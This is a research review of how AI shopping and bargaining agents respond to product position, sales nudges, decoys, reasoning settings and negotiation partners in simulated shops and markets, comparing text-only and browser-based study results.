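A short description of the user could change the models' priorities almost completely. When ABxLab told six models that the user was on a tight budget, they chose mainly by price. When it told them that the user highly valued expert recommendations, they nearly always followed them and mostly ignored price and rating. Personas had a similar effect in the social dilemmas, where models followed strong priorities but barely distinguished between moderate ones.

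### Position and model updates

All three models in ACES favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. If all eight products were identical, the coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top left one 37% of the time and the bottom right one 4% of the time. Without any position effect, it would pick each one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the two on the right. If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its seller could more than double the price without Claude Sonnet 4 choosing it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by 17%.

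Order also mattered when there were only two products. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the one it saw first about 94% of the time in ABxLab, whatever the prices and ratings. When price and rating were equal, 13 of the 17 models were sensitive to order, and most of them favoured the product they saw second.

Allouah and colleagues found that telling the models to ignore position didn't significantly change the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced them for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also telling the models to prioritise price had a much larger effect on their sensitivity to price. A 10% price cut then raised the odds of a purchase by 81% to 165%, though some of the position effect remained.

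Studies from 2026 suggest that position effects are less general than these results imply. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that, on average, models recommended hotels in the second to fifth positions only 2 to 4 percentage points less often than the first. Most models were almost neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort. Since the ACES models didn't use extended reasoning, their position effects may be larger than those of an agent that does. But explaining a choice before making it worsened position effects in the small models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

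A model update can change which products sell even if the shop stays the same. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top. The Fitbit Versa's share of fitness-watch choices fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp became the favourite. Allouah and colleagues also repeated their main experiment in September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row was significantly stronger, even though the model's name was the same.

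A poster version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues covers the newer Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It again reports that models prefer cheaper, better-rated products and differ in how they respond to a product's position. The direction of the price and rating effects may therefore persist across models, but researchers need to re-estimate their exact size for each one.

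### What a seller's claim is worth

Sellers and shops can also influence an agent with nudges, which change how a product is presented without changing the product itself. In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues added one of ten short sentences below a product's title. With prices and ratings equal, the nudges shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 56, but Llama 4 Maverick's by only 10. The most effective sentence described the product as a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". That offer is a real incentive for cheese or deodorant, but it worked nearly as well on durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, which few people need two of.

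For a product with a 10% chance of being picked in ACES, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A warning that few items remained did little or nothing to raise it with any of these models.

Percentages like these can hide differences between strong nudges, because a product can't win more than 100% of the time. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got round this by raising the price of the nudged product until the model picked it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the nudged product when it costs a fraction *g* more, then

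price equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

They ran 113,472 trials with seven models. Each prompt described two closely matched headphones or coffee machines, and the model answered "Left" or "Right", so there were no pages to browse. Each product carried the nudge equally often and came first equally often. These are some of the results for GPT-4o with headphones:

| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price equivalent |
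|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 72% | 22.3% |

The best-seller claim was worth far more than the neutral sentence, although the two had similar effects at equal prices. If these results held for blenders, the claim would let a seller charge about $45 and still win half the sales against an identical blender priced at $40, while the neutral sentence would be worth only 80 cents. The last row is more surprising because both products have the same return rate. The positive wording won less often than the stock warning at equal prices, yet it was worth about fourteen times as much.

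A high price equivalent can also mean that a model is not very sensitive to price. If the nudge adds *c* to a product's appeal and each unit of *g* subtracts *k*, the price equivalent is *c*/*k*, which is large when *k* is small. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with the stronger best-seller claims even at more than double the price. But with no nudge, it still picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%. Claude Sonnet was so sensitive to price that an expert recommendation had a price equivalent of only 1.6%, even though it made the model favor a product at equal prices.

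The price equivalent of a nudge also seems to depend on the other products. Using the coefficients from ACES, Allouah and colleagues estimated that "Overall Pick" was worth a price rise of 65% to 138%, far more than sellers' claims were worth to GPT-4o. The models and labels differed, which may explain much of this gap. But Buecheler and colleagues also used nearly identical products, and ABxLab showed that price usually matters more when ratings are equal. A nudge may therefore be worth less money when the products are otherwise similar.

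Buecheler and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranking of the results more than the exact percentages. Each category had only six pairs of products, and the price equivalent of the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Rephrasing the task moved some estimates by up to 8 percentage points.

Sellers can benefit without knowing these figures. Allouah and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one product's title, using only the product's real features and its competitors' simulated sales. On average, the new titles raised the product's share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

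### What the shops leave out

In these shops, the agent buys for a stranger. A real assistant might know that the user returned a noisy blender last year or already owns jars that fit one brand. The one-sentence profiles in ABxLab are a poor substitute for that history. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, by contrast, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price, and agents then traded the volunteers' real belongings.

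ABxLab includes delivery and returns only as nudges, such as "This product qualifies for free shipping" or a warning that the sale is final. Researchers can see whether a nudge changes the agent's choice, but the simulation has no late deliveries or return costs. ACES has no product pages, so the agent can't read a review that explains why people returned a product. Both shops show the agent every option, so neither can be used to test what happens when its search misses the best one.

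The agent also has no good reason to leave without buying. *Preference Is Not Permission* uses a range of actions, from recommending a product to adding it to the basket to completing the purchase. It also tested a safeguard in which a second model reads the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information isn't enough to justify the purchase, the agent can at most ask the user to confirm. A shop that records only which product the agent picked can't measure this kind of caution.

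No money changes hands in ACES or ABxLab, so there are no complaints or refunds to show whether the user was satisfied. Real sellers also set their prices for a reason, whereas a randomised shop may make an excellent product very cheap by chance. An agent that distrusts the low price could therefore be making a mistake in the simulation, even if the same distrust would be sensible with real sellers.

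### When is a strong response a good default?

When two products differ only in price, an agent should buy the cheaper one for almost any user. Picking it every time is a sign of competence, even if people in an experiment do so less reliably. The same applies to choosing the higher-rated product when everything else, including the number of reviews, is equal.

Even when there is a trade-off, always making the same choice can be the best default. Suppose blender B costs $20 more than blender A, and half of all users value B's extra half star at $10 while the other half value it at $40. Buying B for everyone leaves the first half $10 worse off than buying A and the second half $20 better off, an average gain of $5. An agent that knows nothing else about its users should always buy B. If it could ask each user first, the average gain would rise to $10, so asking is worthwhile if users value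 the time and trouble of answering at less than $5.

Relying heavily on ratings is harder to justify when the ratings are unreliable. Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality, and one headset in their shop had a rating based on two reviews. Suppose individual reviews of a blender have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The average of nine reviews then has a standard error of 0.4, so B's half-star lead over a blender with thousands of reviews could easily be due to chance. The ACES models were more likely to choose products with more reviews. But the formula treats ratings and review counts as separate effects, so it can't show whether the models gave less weight to a high rating when it came from few reviews.

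An agent should consider how large a difference in price or rating is, even when it knows nothing about the user's preferences, since few people would pay as much for an extra tenth of a star as for an extra full star. It should also do so when the user has stated a preference, because someone on a tight budget may still want to pay $2 more for a blender with a much better rating.

Some preference for the top row could be reasonable, since a product in a real shop may be there because it sells well. An "Overall Pick" label may also carry information. But these reasons can't justify favouring the product in whichever tab the agent happened to open second, or paying 22% more for a product because the seller wrote that nine in ten buyers keep it rather than that one in ten returns it.

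## Does the same effect appear in a text question and in a shop?

No study yet appears to have tested the effects compared here with the same models facing the same choice in text and in a shop. The closest evidence comes from separate studies that tested similar effects in different settings, usually with different models.

### Nudges in a game and in a shop

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a text version of a game that psychologists had used to study nudges in people. The model gets a table with prizes as rows and baskets as columns. It is told how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket holds. Opening a cell reveals that number and usually deducts 2 points. The model can open any number of cells before picking a basket, and its score is the value of the basket's contents minus these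 deductions. Like a shopper, it has to decide how much to find out before choosing.

Suppose prize X is worth 5 points and prize Y is worth 25.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of X | 8 | 4 |
| Number of Y | 3 | 5 |
| Total value | 115 | 145 |

A player who opens only the two cells for Y pays 4 points, picks basket 2 and earns 141.

The researchers added four kinds of nudge. The first is a default. Before the player opens anything, the game offers the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth, which here would be basket 1. The second, a suggestion, recommends a random basket and opens one of its fullest cells for free. The third, highlighting, makes one row cheaper to open than the others. The fourth opens six cells in advance, three of them picked by a model of human decision-making as the most useful to see. Picking those three this way instead of at random raised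 the earnings of people and of some language models.

People took the default basket in 88% of games that offered it, compared with 51% when the same basket was not the default. The eight models took it 89% to 100% of the time. They differed more from people on suggestions. People followed a suggestion made at the start 37% of the time, while the models followed it 62% to 99% of the time. Showing the models examples of people's games made some of them gather information more like people, but they remained too sensitive to the nudges.

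Taking every default worked fairly well. Models that did so earned about 180 points per game, compared with 175 for people and about 184 for the best known strategy. Following the suggestions earned fewer points, because the suggested basket was random. Frequently following a nudge is therefore clearly a mistake only when the nudge contains little useful information.

The version published in June 2026, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, added six newer models. Seven of its 14 models also appear in ABxLab, the simulated shop where Cherep and colleagues placed short sales messages under product titles. The table compares how often these seven models took the default in the game with how far the messages shifted their choices in the shop.

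| | Took the default in the game | Effect in the shop (points) | Effect in the shop, prices and ratings equal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | (−4.0) | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 | similar to people | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | similar to people | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | similar to people | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | similar to people | 30.5 | 35.4 |
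| People | 88% | 9.9 | not tested |

"Similar" means that the difference from people was not statistically significant, and the figure in parentheses is not significant either.

The general direction of the effect carries over, since nudges moved most of these models in both settings, but the comparison with people is less consistent. All eight of the original models followed early suggestions more often than people did, while only eight of the 17 models in ABxLab responded more strongly than people to the sales messages.

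The results show no sign that the models' ranking in the game carries over to the shop. With prices and ratings equal, sales messages had an average effect of 33 points on the three models that almost always took the default in the game, and 48 points on the four that behaved like people. Using the game to choose a shopping agent that resists sales messages would have worked no better than guessing. However, seven models are too few to establish that the ranking reverses, and GPT-4o Mini's strong preference for the second product it saw may have hidden part of its response to the messages.

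Several things changed besides the setting:

- **Models.** Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini appear in both the 2025 version of the game and ABxLab.
- **Nudges.** The game used defaults, suggestions, cheaper information and cells opened in advance. The shop used sentences such as "This product is a best seller!".
- **Prompts.** The game tested models with plain instructions, with a request to reason step by step, and with examples of people's play. In the shop, the prompt always asked the agent to write down its reasoning and keep notes.
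- **Goals and costs.** The game had a stated goal and charged for information. In the shop, the agent had to pick "the best product" and could read both pages for free.

The difference between the nudges may explain why the ranking did not carry over. A random suggestion is weak evidence that a basket is good, while a recommendation from a product-review site is better evidence about a product. A model that judges evidence well could ignore the random suggestion but follow the recommendation, and so look resistant in the game and easily influenced in the shop.

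Cherep and colleagues report that a further experiment in the supplement to the 2026 paper showed that sensitivity to nudges carries over to an environment with real data. They caution that one can't tell from the game how large the effects will be in every realistic setting.

### Does more reasoning protect an agent?

The 2026 version of the game also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before each step. With minimal reasoning, it chose the default basket 99% of the time. This share fell as reasoning increased, and with medium reasoning it was lower than people's. But in games with a default, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much.

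Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested reasoning in a simulated grocery store. A GUI agent operates software through its graphical user interface, such as the buttons and menus on a web page. They drew on dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Some nudges, such as a preselected product, work without much thought from the chooser, while others, such as information about what other customers liked, work only if the chooser takes it in.

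This led to three hypotheses. The first was that both kinds of nudge would influence agents. The second was that more reasoning would weaken the effect of the preselected default, because the agent would compare the products before accepting the default. The third was that more reasoning would strengthen the effect of the customer information, because the agent would give it more attention.

The researchers ran 3,600 agents based on six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Half of the agents had reasoning off and half had it set to high. Each agent bought groceries for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. In a third of the runs, the store had already selected one product in each category. In another third, a label stated that one product had the highest customer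 satisfaction in its category. The rest had no nudge. Each product was the nudged one in half of the runs, so a preference for a particular product could not move the average rate of choosing the nudged product far from 50%.

| Share choosing the target product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Customer-satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

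All three hypotheses held on average, but the effect behind the third was small. Halimeh and colleagues report that the high reasoning setting multiplied the odds of choosing the labelled product by 1.71. Because the share was already 96%, it rose by only about two percentage points. The increase came mostly from the smaller models. GPT-5.4 Mini went from 91% to 99%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such rise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time at both settings, so its share could not have risen.

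The weaker effect of defaults came mainly from the larger models. High reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's share from 84% to 48%, so the default had essentially no effect on its choices. The researchers had not predicted this split between large and small models and leave it to later studies.

In both an abstract game and a shop, more reasoning made models less likely to accept the default. This is the best evidence here that a result from an abstract game also holds in a shop. Because the models and defaults were different, it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. It also suggests that a shopping agent on a cheap, low-reasoning setting may leave the shop's preselected extras in the basket.

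With more reasoning, GPT-5 followed fewer early suggestions in the game, but agents in the store followed the satisfaction label slightly more often. The game's suggestions were random, whereas an agent that knows little else about two cartons of milk has a good reason to choose the one that customers liked more. The researchers had switched the label between products, making it arbitrary, but the agents had no way to know that. Following it more often may therefore reflect careful use of the available evidence rather than a stronger bias.

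### Decoys

A decoy is an inferior option that makes another option look better. Suppose a shop adds a third blender, C, to the two from the earlier examples.

| | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Blender A | $40 | 4.1 |
| Blender B | $60 | 4.6 |
| Blender C (decoy) | $70 | 4.5 |

C costs more than B and has a lower rating, so nobody who cares only about price and rating should buy it. It is not clearly worse than A, because it has a higher rating. If a model picks A and B equally often when they are the only choices, adding C should leave the split at 50–50. A decoy effect would raise B's share, perhaps to 65%, because B beats C on both price and rating, while A does not.

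The third portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's test was worse than both of the others, so it was not a decoy in this sense. The formula used for the ACES shop rules out decoy effects by assumption.

Text-only studies have found decoy effects in language models. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and choose between job candidates. Adding a decoy, a candidate clearly worse than one of the others, made both models more likely to pick that better candidate. The effect remained when the prompt warned about decoys, and irrelevant details such as the decoy's gender made it stronger. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied whether training models to follow instructions affects this and other biases. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), they found the decoy effect in models trained this way. The same paper puts the effect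 of decoys on people's choices at 20% to 30%.

In *Biased decisions of large language models* (2025), Kevin Bösch tested decoys on agents that use a graphical interface. Halimeh and colleagues, who include Bösch, report that the decoy systematically influenced which products the agents chose. The effect is therefore in the same direction as in the text-only studies. Their summary doesn't give the size of the effect, so we can't tell from it whether decoys are stronger or weaker in a shop than in a text question.

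The agreement is still useful, because an effect found in text could easily disappear on a web page. For the decoy to work, the agent has to notice that C is worse than B on both features, which is harder when the details are on separate pages or there are many other products. Decoys that work on people in short questions do not always work in real marketplaces. A matched test would compare how often the agent chooses B with and without C in each format.

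### A purchase described in text

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used a task halfway between a game and a shop. The model reads the prices and written quality descriptions of two versions of a product, such as a standard and a premium chef's knife, and chooses one. It has no page to browse. The full experiment had 140,000 trials with 100 products and 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

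The neutral prompt says only that the user needs the product, in words like "I need a blender". The other versions add a sentence about the circumstances, which should make the purchase feel like either a treat or a practical task. For example, the user may be browsing a specialist shop's page with staff picks, or a marketplace page sorted by price. The two products and their prices stay the same.

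The researchers tested a theory of how such details affect people. It describes the value of a product with quality *q* and price *p* as

*u* = *α*_Q *q* − *α*_P *p*,

where *α*_Q and *α*_P are the weights the buyer puts on quality and price. According to the theory, people first decide what kind of purchase they are making. If it feels like a treat, they give quality more weight and price less.

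A different process could produce the same choice. Suppose a model normally values a full star at $30, so blender B's extra half star is worth $15, less than the $20 it costs. If the idea of a treat raises the value of a star to $60, the half star is worth $30 and the model buys B. It would also buy B if it still valued a star at $30 but added a flat $15 to the value of any premium product. The two explanations lead to different predictions for other products. For a premium blender with a full extra star, the model would pay up to $60 more under the first explanation but only $45 more under the second.

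All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase felt like a treat than when it felt practical, on average more than twice as often. To see whether the models had changed how much weight they gave to price and quality, the researchers slightly varied the prices and descriptions for the ten models whose answer probabilities they could read. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and circumstance. In 62%, only one of the two changed in the predicted direction, and in 12% neither did. If each change had been a coin flip, the figures would have been 25%, 50% and 25%. The situation reliably changed what the models bought, but mostly not by changing the weights as the theory predicts.

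This makes it harder to forecast purchases from a short question. The neutral prompt produced choices much closer to those for a treat than for a practical purchase, so a short question may overstate how often an agent will pay extra on a page sorted by price. An evaluator could measure that gap for one pair of products, but correcting for it might not work for another pair, because the change in price sensitivity varied so much between models and situations.

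Some responses were more stable. Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality in both kinds of situation, as most agents do in simulated shops. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the circumstances, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive. But the shop was only a sentence in the prompt, so Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov did not test whether an actual page with staff picks or sorted prices has the same effect as a description of one.

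### Classic experiments in a browser

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten experiments from psychology and economics. The agents have to operate the pages themselves in a web browser, as people do in online studies. The experiments include a task about risk, repeated two-player games, and a foraging task in which the player decides when to leave one source of rewards and spend time travelling to another. The foraging task resembles a shopper's decision whether to keep searching, but none of the ten experiments involves buying a product.

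Fernandez and colleagues use the Stroop task to illustrate why the format matters. In this task, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. A text prompt that states the word and the ink colour tests whether the model understands the instructions. On a screen with a two-second limit, the task also tests whether the agent can see the colour, ignore the word and respond in time.

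The benchmark scores agents at three levels: whether the agent completed the experiment, how accurately it performed compared with people, and whether its choices show the patterns the experiment usually produces in people, such as returning cooperation in a repeated game. Preferences count only at the third level because, as the researchers point out, a preference in one direction is no better than a preference in the other.

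Four models that can process images each attempted every experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. Many sessions ended before the experiment was complete. The completed sessions reliably reproduced some human patterns but never reproduced others, and the results varied sharply between tasks and models.

A pattern can also be missing because the agent lacks the skill to do the task. An agent that struggles with the buttons may make too few choices to show its attitude to risk. When a session has too little data to test a pattern, CogArena therefore leaves that pattern out instead of counting it as absent. Studies of shopping agents need a similar rule for runs in which the agent never opened blender B's page.

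The researchers repeated four experiments with the same tasks but without screenshots, giving the agents only the page's underlying text and a list of the things they could click. Scores fell by 31% to 53%, and the drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments. The agents had evidently been using the images. But removing the images may also have removed information they needed, so the lower scores do not show that their preferences differ between text and screen.

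### What the comparisons support

ACES could support a cleaner test. Allouah and colleagues say their method works with either a visual web page or structured product data, such as a ranked list. Researchers could give one model the same products, prices and labels in both forms, and also ask it a short text question about the same choice. Until someone tests the effects above this way, the verdicts must stay tentative.

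| Effect | Abstract or text result | More realistic result | Same models? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following nudges | Most models follow defaults and suggestions more than people do | Sales messages sway most models, but only eight of 17 more than people | Seven in common | Direction carries over, ranking does not appear to. No matched test, because the nudges differ |
| More reasoning, with a default | GPT-5 takes the default less often | Share falls from 92% to 86% in a grocery store | No | Same direction. No matched test |
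| More reasoning, with a recommendation | GPT-5 follows fewer random suggestions | Share rises from 96% to 98% for a satisfaction label | No | Opposite directions, but the label looks more informative. No matched test |
| Decoys | Decoys sway GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in hiring choices | Decoys sway agents that use a graphical shop | Unknown | Same direction, sizes not compared. No matched test |
| Treat or practical purchase | Premium choices more than double on average | Not tested on a shop page | – | Unknown |
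| Classic experiments | Text versions exist, mostly tested on other models | Some human patterns appear in a browser and others do not | Mostly no | Mixed. The test without screenshots changes the format but does not isolate preferences |

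## Do results from bargaining games hold when agents trade in markets?

Agents in simulated shops usually take prices as given. If the seller or its agent can haggle, the price also depends on what the other side will accept. The ultimatum game is the simplest version of this problem, because the proposer has to guess which offers the responder would refuse.

### Offers from ten models

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) gave ten models the proposer's role in the ultimatum game. It copied a 2011 experiment in villages in northeast India, where the sum to divide ranged from 20 rupees (under two hours of local wages) to 20,000 rupees (about 1,600 hours), and added a sum of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in every condition. The models also played the dictator game with similar wording, and comparing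 the two games shows whether a model offers more when the other player can refuse.

| | Average ultimatum offer, sums up to 20,000 rupees | Offered more than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
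| People (2011) | 19% | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Five models offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to tell the two games apart. A proposer who would freely give away 30% has no reason to offer less when a refusal would mean losing everything. The instructions may be partly responsible. In both games, they state that the smallest possible offer leaves the proposer with the most money, and in the ultimatum game they add a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. The 2011 researchers chose this wording to get low offers, and people offered 19%, compared with about 40% in most ultimatum games. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2% offer may therefore reflect the advice in the prompt more than a selfish tendency, especially since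 models' ultimatum offers vary so much with how the game is described.

People in the 2011 experiment offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Of the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro did this consistently. The others' offers stayed flat or fluctuated. Most models also offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of their own, which had no clear effect on people's offers. Results at one price may therefore not predict well how a model would bargain at another.

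### What a bargaining game leaves out

Suppose a shop paid $40 for blender B, and the user would pay at most $70. A sale creates $30 of value, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it. A seller that left the buyer 45% of this value, as GPT-5.1 did in the ultimatum game, would charge $56.50. A seller that left the buyer 4%, as DeepSeek-R1 did, would charge $68.80. Both players in the ultimatum game know the sum they are splitting, but a seller in a shop couldn't calculate either price, because the buyer keeps the $70 private and the seller keeps the $40 private.

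Players in the game are also assigned a partner, so they don't have to search for one. The game has no product to describe, no spending limit set by a user, and no second seller with a better offer.

In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) ran more than 80,000 two-player games between 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, varying what the players knew about each other and whether they could write freely.

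- In bargaining, the players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with every delay. A player who gets a share *p* of the sum *M* in round *t* earns *Mδ*^(*t*−1)*p*, where *δ* is the discount factor per round.
- In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price for a product that they may value differently.
- In persuasion, the seller knows whether a product is good and tries to get the buyer to buy it at a fixed price.

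In the standard theory of bargaining, words don't matter. If both players have a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, both know it, and both care only about money, they agree at once, and the first proposer gets (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9²), or 53%. When language models played, free text raised the total value that the players kept in bargaining by one or two percentage points, but it barely changed the share of negotiation games with an efficient outcome (a sale when both sides could gain, and no sale otherwise). That share rose by about 7 to 13 points when the players knew each other's valuations.

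Persuasion is the closest of the three to reading a seller's product page. Buyers made worse decisions when sellers could write freely instead of just recommending the product or not. The share of good products they bought fell by 9 to 19 points, and they also avoided fewer of the bad ones. A game without words would not show this effect.

A model's success also depended on its opponent. In bargaining, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most as the second player. Mistral Large did best against it as the first player, despite ranking 11th of 13 in that role overall. Polachek and colleagues could not detect such effects because their proposers never faced an actual responder.

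Stricter rules of exchange make models' behaviour more alike only in some respects. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two models bargain. When offers had to follow a fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement. Without that format, the agreement rates were about 97% and 93%, only one or two fewer deals in 30. In an auction where bidding one's true valuation is always the best strategy, one model bid its true valuation in every trial and the other in 3.3% of trials.

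### Haggling with a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost (an estimate by GPT-4o), and only the buyer knew the budget. The agents could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model.

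The researchers used five buyer budgets, which for a blender with a $60 retail price and a $40 wholesale cost would be $72, $60, $50, $40 and $32. At $32, the only correct result is no deal, because any sale would exceed the buyer's budget or break the seller's instruction not to sell below cost.

| | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
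| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The two weakest models broke both limits most often. Among the rest, better negotiators were not more likely to stay within the budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it exceeded the budget more often than GPT-4o Mini did, so a user who can't afford to overspend may prefer GPT-4o Mini.

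Some buyer agents paid more than the retail price when they had a generous budget, equivalent to $72 for a $60 blender. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, even though the buyer's instructions said to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided overpaying, while the other four models overpaid at least occasionally.

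Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with the largest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than buyers with the smallest budgets. They suggest that a large budget makes agents settle early. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer who keeps to a $50 budget can only buy a $60 blender at a discount of at least 17%. A fairer test would compare buyers with $60 and $72 budgets, since neither budget forces a discount.

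The price depended heavily on the strength of the models. In 39 negotiations that every pair completed, DeepSeek-R1 got 6% off when buying from a copy of itself and 17% off when buying from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 got only 3% off when buying from DeepSeek-R1. On a $60 blender, those discounts would mean prices of about $56, $50 and $58.

GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are the only two models that Polachek and colleagues also tested. GPT-3.5 offered far more than DeepSeek-R1 in the ultimatum game, and it also made larger concessions as a seller. This is consistent with carry-over, but two models would rank in the same order by chance half the time. GPT-3.5 is also the less capable model, so it may have conceded more because it bargained badly, not because it was generous.

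### When several sellers reply

A negotiation between two agents leaves out competition. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents representing restaurants or contractors. A customer agent searches for businesses, chooses which to contact, and asks about prices and features such as parking. The business agents reply with messages or formal proposals, and the customer agent pays for the proposal it accepts.

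The customer's utility is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a fully suitable purchase is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, *V* is $40. A suitable meal for $22 gives the customer a utility of $18, while a $15 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for gives −$15. The cheapest proposal can therefore be the worst.

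GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility when given the three best-matching businesses. Agents that had to search for businesses themselves did worse.

The agents strongly preferred the business that replied first. The first proposal won 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. Even in the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's place in the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although position did affect choices on some product pages.

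Bansal and colleagues conclude that a fast reply gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage and outweighs quality. The evidence for the advantage is stronger than the evidence that speed outweighs quality. Their test of search order used three identical businesses. If the proposals in the test of reply order were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The result would then show that agents don't wait to compare offers, but not how much quality they would give up for speed.

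In another experiment, when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer utility fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. But GPT-4o's customers lost the least even though it strongly preferred first proposals, so that preference can't fully explain the losses. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and some may have chosen the wrong ones.

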